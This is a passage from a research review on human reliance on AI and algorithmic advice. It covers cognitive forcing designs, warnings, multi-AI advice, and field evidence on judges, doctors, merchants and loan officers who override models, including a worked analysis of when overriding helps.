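In the judge-advisor experiments, people followed advice much less, moving only 39% of the way towards it on average. One plausible reason is that judges first write down their own estimate, which the film and puzzle participants did not have to do.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone think at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in three designs. In the first, people made a decision before seeing the advice and could then change their decision. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

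The 199 people in the analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

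Designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance but did not make people more accurate overall. Going by the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with these designs, compared with 72% when they saw the advice right away. Every group that used the AI did worse than the AI alone. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, but the groups were too small to rank them.

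Other evidence suggests that each design has a weakness. Advice on request protects people only if they sometimes don't ask, and the film participants asked about five times out of six. Deciding first did not stop the medical students advised by GPT-4o from abandoning right answers when its advice was wrong. Deciding first also loses much of the time an AI could save, because the person still has to do the task. A forced wait helped people in Park's visual recognition tasks use good and bad algorithms differently, but a clinician who received 40 recommendations a day would spend 20 minutes waiting.

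The type of question people have to consider may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better, or even worse.

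### Disclaimers, highlighted doubt and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard law-school admission questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was bad.

One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with the uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

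The first two columns of figures below give the results for the law-school questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two show how often people would have correctly followed or rejected the advice if it had been right in 50% or 90% of those cases.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Right choice if 50% of advice is right | Right choice if 90% of advice is right |
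|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 62% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 63% | 60.5% | 58.5% |

Highlighting and hiding the answer both made people reject more wrong advice. People also seemed to reject more right advice, though this could be due to chance. If that second effect is real, both remedies would do harm with a model that is usually right.

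Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by comparing how often people followed good advice and bad advice. Only the reminder improved it, and only on the law-school questions. The paper makes a dozen comparisons of this kind, and a result this strong would appear by chance in about one in 25, so it needs to be replicated. On the bean estimates, hiding the answer cut the share of people who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%.

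A reminder may also stop working once people have seen it hundreds of times, and participants in this experiment saw it only four times in about ten minutes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to false answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

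More specific information seemed to work better in that review. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most studies measure only reliance, so they can't show whether a warning failed because people did not doubt the answer or because they doubted it but did not check it.

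A remedy can also reduce reliance without any sign that people judge advice better. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short essays with an AI's suggestions. Those who first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values used about 20% less of its text. The task had no wrong answers to reject, so the result matters mainly to people who want more original writing.

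### Advice from several AIs

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that chatbots encourage people to defer to them because they speak with a single voice, and that several voices would leave people to compare views themselves. Tsuchiya and Baba tested a similar idea by giving 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time.

People made better decisions with three AIs than with one when predicting someone's income (73.7% right compared with 70.6%) and whether someone would want a second date (medians of 68% and 64%). The difference was not reliable for predictions of reoffending. Five AIs were not reliably better than one in any of the tasks.

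Agreement among the AIs strongly affected whether people changed their answers. In the income task, when all three AIs agreed on the right answer, people who had started with a wrong one switched 90% of the time. When all three agreed on a wrong answer, people who had started with the right one kept it only 21% of the time. When one of the three dissented, people corrected a wrong first answer 46% of the time and kept a right one 60% of the time.

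People had good reason to take agreement seriously. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree, but the majority is right only 70% of the time when one dissents. But two chatbots trained on much the same text may make the same errors, and then their agreement is much weaker evidence. A user can't tell from unanimous advice alone whether the errors are independent.

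### When an extra step is worth its cost

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, the forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. On those figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 / (5 + 19)). This threshold is rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages.

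An organisation may still want the forcing step with a better AI if mistakes do more harm when the advice is wrong than when it is right. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the step is worthwhile if a mistake does at least five times as much harm when the advice is wrong as when it is right.

Users may also reject the remedies that work. In the meal experiment, people handled the AI's wrong recommendations best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Bo and colleagues' participants found the advice less helpful with every remedy than without one. Ghosh and colleagues' participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, although the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance more. A company that chooses designs by user preference could therefore choose a less effective one.

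One way to reduce the losses is to force people to think only about the recommendations that the model marks as uncertain. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations and marks 20 of them as uncertain. Ten of the 100 are wrong, and 8 of those 10 are among the 20 marked uncertain. The table applies the gains and losses from the meal experiment to this example.

| Where the forcing step applies | Right decisions gained | Right decisions lost | Net change |
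|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 recommendations | 1.9 | 4.5 | −2.6 |
| The 20 uncertain ones | 1.5 | 0.6 | +0.9 |

As with hedged chatbot answers, this works only if most of the recommendations the model marks as uncertain are wrong. People might also assume that a recommendation without a forcing step is safe, and so be less likely to catch the two wrong ones that the model did not mark.

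## When overriding a model helps and when it costs

People at work often override models, and it is hard to tell whether they were right, because nobody sees what would have happened if they had followed the advice. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have turned up for trial. People may also override a model because they want something it doesn't measure, so doing worse on the model's target does not prove they made a mistake.

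### Bail judges and a risk score

Bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large American city. A points formula used facts such as age and past arrests to score each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again. It recommended jail for the 16% with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to jail.

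Some judges may override the formula only because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. To remove this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or get arrested. The formula would release the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. The judge released 70 of those, of whom 11 missed court or were arrested, and jailed the other ten. Because nobody knows how those ten would have behaved, the formula's choices could have led to anywhere from 11 to 21 violations, so the judge's 16 could be better or worse. Without a way to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anything from 0% to 98%.

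The researchers narrowed this range by comparing judges. Defendants were assigned to judges largely by chance, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score, and the people they released show roughly what would happen if the court released all low scorers. If 13 in every 80 of them broke the rules, the judge with 16 violations did worse than the formula. Where no judge released almost everyone, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges.

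Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The judges who beat the formula had about as much experience as the others and overrode it about as often and for similar defendants. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the formula left out. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a witness. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the less accurate judges said they put more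 weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money.

A court can't easily let only the best 10% of judges override the formula, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably who they are. The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the results may not apply to courts where judges question defendants first.

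### A trial in which the judge did better than the score

In another court, overriding the score was often the better choice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding whether to demand cash bail. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them less accurate.

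*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a trial covering 1,891 cases. When the judge saw the recommendation, decisions matched it 70% of the time. Relying on the score alone would have led to harsh bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

The two studies used different risk tools and measured success differently. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the formula at the same release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as given. A tool could rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail too often, and so would do well in the first test and badly in the second.

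### Goals that the score leaves out

By law, the bail judges could consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. Judges who sentence convicted people also consider blame, deterrence and the chance of reform. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing after judges began to receive scores that predicted reoffending. The scores led judges to change some sentences, but judges also departed from the advice in systematic ways. The researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

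An earlier version of the paper reports that judges were lenient to young defendants even though young people are more likely to reoffend. That is a mistake if the only goal is to prevent crime, but many people think the young deserve more mercy, and a score that predicts reoffending doesn't reflect that view. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied. This is harder to defend because it may reflect bias.

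In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, if judges had always followed the algorithm's advice, there would have been shorter sentences and less imprisonment, but slightly more reoffending. Whether that is an improvement depends on how people weigh less punishment against more reoffending.

Judges may also follow or ignore advice to protect themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that lenient advice raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that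 advice changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, which fits the idea that people fear blame for errors they make when they go against a recommendation.

Ignoring a model can protect people from its arbitrary features. Two equally accurate models can give the same college applicant different scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on college admissions, found that these differences barely affected the decisions of admissions staff, which is good for applicants whose outcomes would otherwise depend on the choice of model. However, staff who pay little attention to scores in general would also miss the useful information in them.

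### Doctors

Researchers can also ask experts whether an override was justified, as they did in the trial of AI Consult at Penda. But reviewers who work from a medical record can't know what a patient said if the clinician didn't write it down, so they may count some good overrides as mistakes.

Evidence on departing from clinical guidelines, which also recommend treatments, is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2021) of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment didn't justify most departures from the guidelines, and many doctors decided no better than at random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely to follow guidelines on their own medication, so some departures may reflect expertise that the guidelines can't include.

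Weighing advice also takes time, even if the doctor doesn't follow it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the expert, and that resolving the contradiction can take considerable time. Suppose a tool contradicts a radiologist on 50 scans, each of which takes four minutes to reconsider, and the radiologist corrects two errors as a result. Each correction takes an average of 100 minutes, which is worthwhile for a missed cancer but perhaps not for a harmless cyst. In Wolczynski and colleagues' simulations, an AI adviser that gave advice only when it was worth the expert's time did better than one that always gave it.

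### Car parts: changing the decision or changing the forecast

Two field experiments on car-parts retailers reached opposite results about letting staff override an algorithm. The first, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), let merchants, the staff who manage the product range, override a data-driven tool's decisions. Their overrides cut profit by 5.77%. They raised profit on products with growing sales but lowered it on mature and declining ones.

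In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the sales forecast that an algorithm used to calculate how much to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher than with no human intervention. The web appendix lists 17,476 products and 24 merchants, who changed the forecasts for about 80% of the established products.

The researchers expected merchants to do best where they had a reason to try, such as a high profit margin, and where the algorithm had little sales history. They also expected merchants to be better able to help with products from large suppliers.

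| Products | Average squared forecast error, algorithm alone | With merchants' changes | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 | No |
| Growing | 5.98 | 2.35 | Yes |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | No |
| From large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 | No |
| From small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 | No |

Merchants' changes raised profit more for large suppliers than for small ones, but did not reliably improve the forecasts for either. Accuracy and profit can differ partly because some errors cost more than others. If a part earns $40 when it sells and costs $2 to keep on the shelf, a forecast that is ten too low loses up to $400, while one that is ten too high loses $20. A merchant who raises the forecast may therefore increase profit while making the forecast less accurate.

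Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when adjustments reduce forecast error. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 90 and the true figure is 100. Raising the forecast to 105 halves the error, but raising it to 115 makes the error larger than before. An adjustment in the right direction therefore helps only if it is less than twice the size of the error. Across many products, the rule is

change in error variance = variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of adjustments and forecast errors.

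Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. The covariance between merchants' adjustments and the algorithm's errors is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. In the experiment, the adjustments themselves added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by offsetting some of the algorithm's errors, a net reduction of about 1,770. Merchants with private information can still do harm if their adjustments add more variance than they remove.

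Merchants' changes raised profit on the 30% of products with the highest total margins, which brought in 91% of the total margin. Much of their effort went into the other products, where the changes made little difference to most and lowered profit on some. The researchers calculate that limiting changes to the top 20% of products would have kept 97% of the overall gain, and limiting them to the top 30% would have slightly increased it.

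The two experiments may have had opposite results because they gave merchants different jobs. A merchant who predicts that a new part will sell well may be using knowledge that the algorithm lacks, but the algorithm is better at calculating how many to send to each store. After the first experiment, George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggested a similar division, with buyers choosing the products and the algorithm allocating them to stores. This explanation is uncertain because the experiments may also have differed in their products and staff. In both experiments, merchants helped with newer products.

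Other companies have had mixed results too. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, managers can override an algorithm's prices. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there and found that overrides can reduce profit. The overrides they had predicted would perform poorly did the most harm. A company could use such predictions to ask managers to reconsider their least promising overrides before the prices change.

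### Loan officers who spot contradictions

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang et al., 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations of these conditions, people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

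The gains came from a small number of corrections. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says that following the algorithm was sensible in most cases and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Disagreement was most useful when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors it listed, for example if it recommended rejecting an applicant mainly because of a steady income and a clean repayment record. A person can notice this conflict without being better than the algorithm at predicting who will repay.

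Showing evaluators the rationale helped them choose when to disagree with the model, though it did not greatly change how often they did. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. This is a better result than most laboratory experiments on explanations produced, perhaps because the evaluators could compare the rationale with the loan application. The medical students who read GPT-4o's explanations had to judge the reasoning from their own knowledge of drugs.

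Officers can also add information by talking to borrowers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that a Chinese company made to small businesses in 2024. An AI recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. One of 24 loan officers then met the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision.

The officers' terms earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms. But on about 43% of loans, the officers' changes lowered profit. Chen and colleagues looked for circumstances that were associated with better or worse changes.

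| Circumstances | Change in profit from the officer's decision, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| The officer recorded information that is hard to put into data, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit | +0.2 to +0.5 points |
| The officer had a conflict of interest or weak oversight, such as a borrower from the same hometown or pressure to approve more loans | −0.6 to −1.0 points |
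| The officer showed signs of distrusting the AI or of tiredness, such as asking for data it had already processed or working at peak hours | −0.2 to −1.5 points |

In July 2024 the company began to judge officers by the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, officers made better use of what they learned from borrowers, and conflicts of interest did less harm, but distrust of the AI and tiredness did more. Paying for results can therefore improve one kind of override and worsen another.

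The overall gain is less certain than these differences, because nobody knows how the loans would have turned out on the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default. The officers also approved 27% more credit per loan than the AI recommended, while profit rose by only 9%. The comparison leaves out what the company could have earned by lending the extra money to someone else.

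An experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta avoids some of these assumptions. They studied 428 lenders that used a machine's credit model to decide how much credit to give business customers, and gave half of the lenders more freedom to depart from it. Chen and colleagues report that the lenders with more freedom saw a larger fall in credit risk, especially for private customers without social media accounts, about whom a model is likely to have less information.

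### Experience, habit and inconsistency

Some people override a model because it contradicts their own experience. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that in a ride-hailing experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023), drivers were less likely to follow advice about where to go if it contradicted how well a place had worked for them before at that time of day.

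Personal experience is evidence, but people often have too little of it. Suppose half of all visits to an airport at a certain hour lead to a quick fare. One in eight drivers who visit three times will get no quick fare, and may conclude that the airport is a bad place to wait. An algorithm that draws on thousands of trips would avoid that mistake, though it might not have data on a road that is closed today. A driver who knows about the closure is right to override the algorithm, but three bad visits are not a good enough reason.

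Frequent overrides can be a sign that people are relying on such evidence. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. People may correct this when they see the results of their own decisions, as Zara's managers seem to have done.

People also lose accuracy by treating similar cases differently from one day to the next. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a field experiment at an aluminium retailer in which researchers modelled each salesperson's past pricing and showed salespeople the prices their models produced. Profit on those quotes rose by 11%. Each model had less information about the customer than the salesperson did, but it applied the salesperson's usual rules consistently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which a model trained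 only to imitate bail judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did.

Overriding a model sometimes does little harm. In Bianchi and Brière's study of automated investment advice, investors lost very little by deciding for themselves whether to act on each alert instead of having their portfolios adjusted automatically.

### When people and a model together beat both

The successful loan and car-parts experiments are not typical of research on people who decide with a model's help. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone and people with the algorithm. The combination performed best in only 16.

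McLaughlin and Spiess suggest designing advice around the person who receives it. They ran an online experiment in which people made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. The designers of the most useful algorithm assumed that people would follow its advice only when unsure, so they aimed it at those cases. People who used it did better than people working alone or any of the algorithms alone. Designing advice this way requires data on the decisions people make without it, to learn where they tend to be unsure or mistaken.

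Better models make it harder for people to add anything. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a model improves accuracy overall only if

(share of wrong advice overridden) / (share of right advice overridden) > (model's accuracy) / (1 − model's accuracy).

Suppose a person overrides 30% of a model's wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones. The person is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but whether the overrides help depends on how often the model is right.

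| Model's accuracy | Wrong advice corrected, per 1,000 cases | Right advice spoiled | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| 96% | 12 | 48 | −36 |

With the most accurate model, a person would have to be more than 24 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice for overriding to help. People who knew the model had improved might choose their overrides more carefully, but they might also stop paying attention. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so people working with a highly accurate AI can get worse results than those working with a less accurate one. He tested this with 181 professional recruiters.

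We can infer little about today's strongest models from the evidence from courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods and a short list of facts, and they could identify only one court or parole system using advanced machine learning. Language models could also read police reports and clinical notes, which until now only the judge could draw on. Judges would then have one less good reason to override the model, but they would still have to decide how much mercy to show a defendant for being young.
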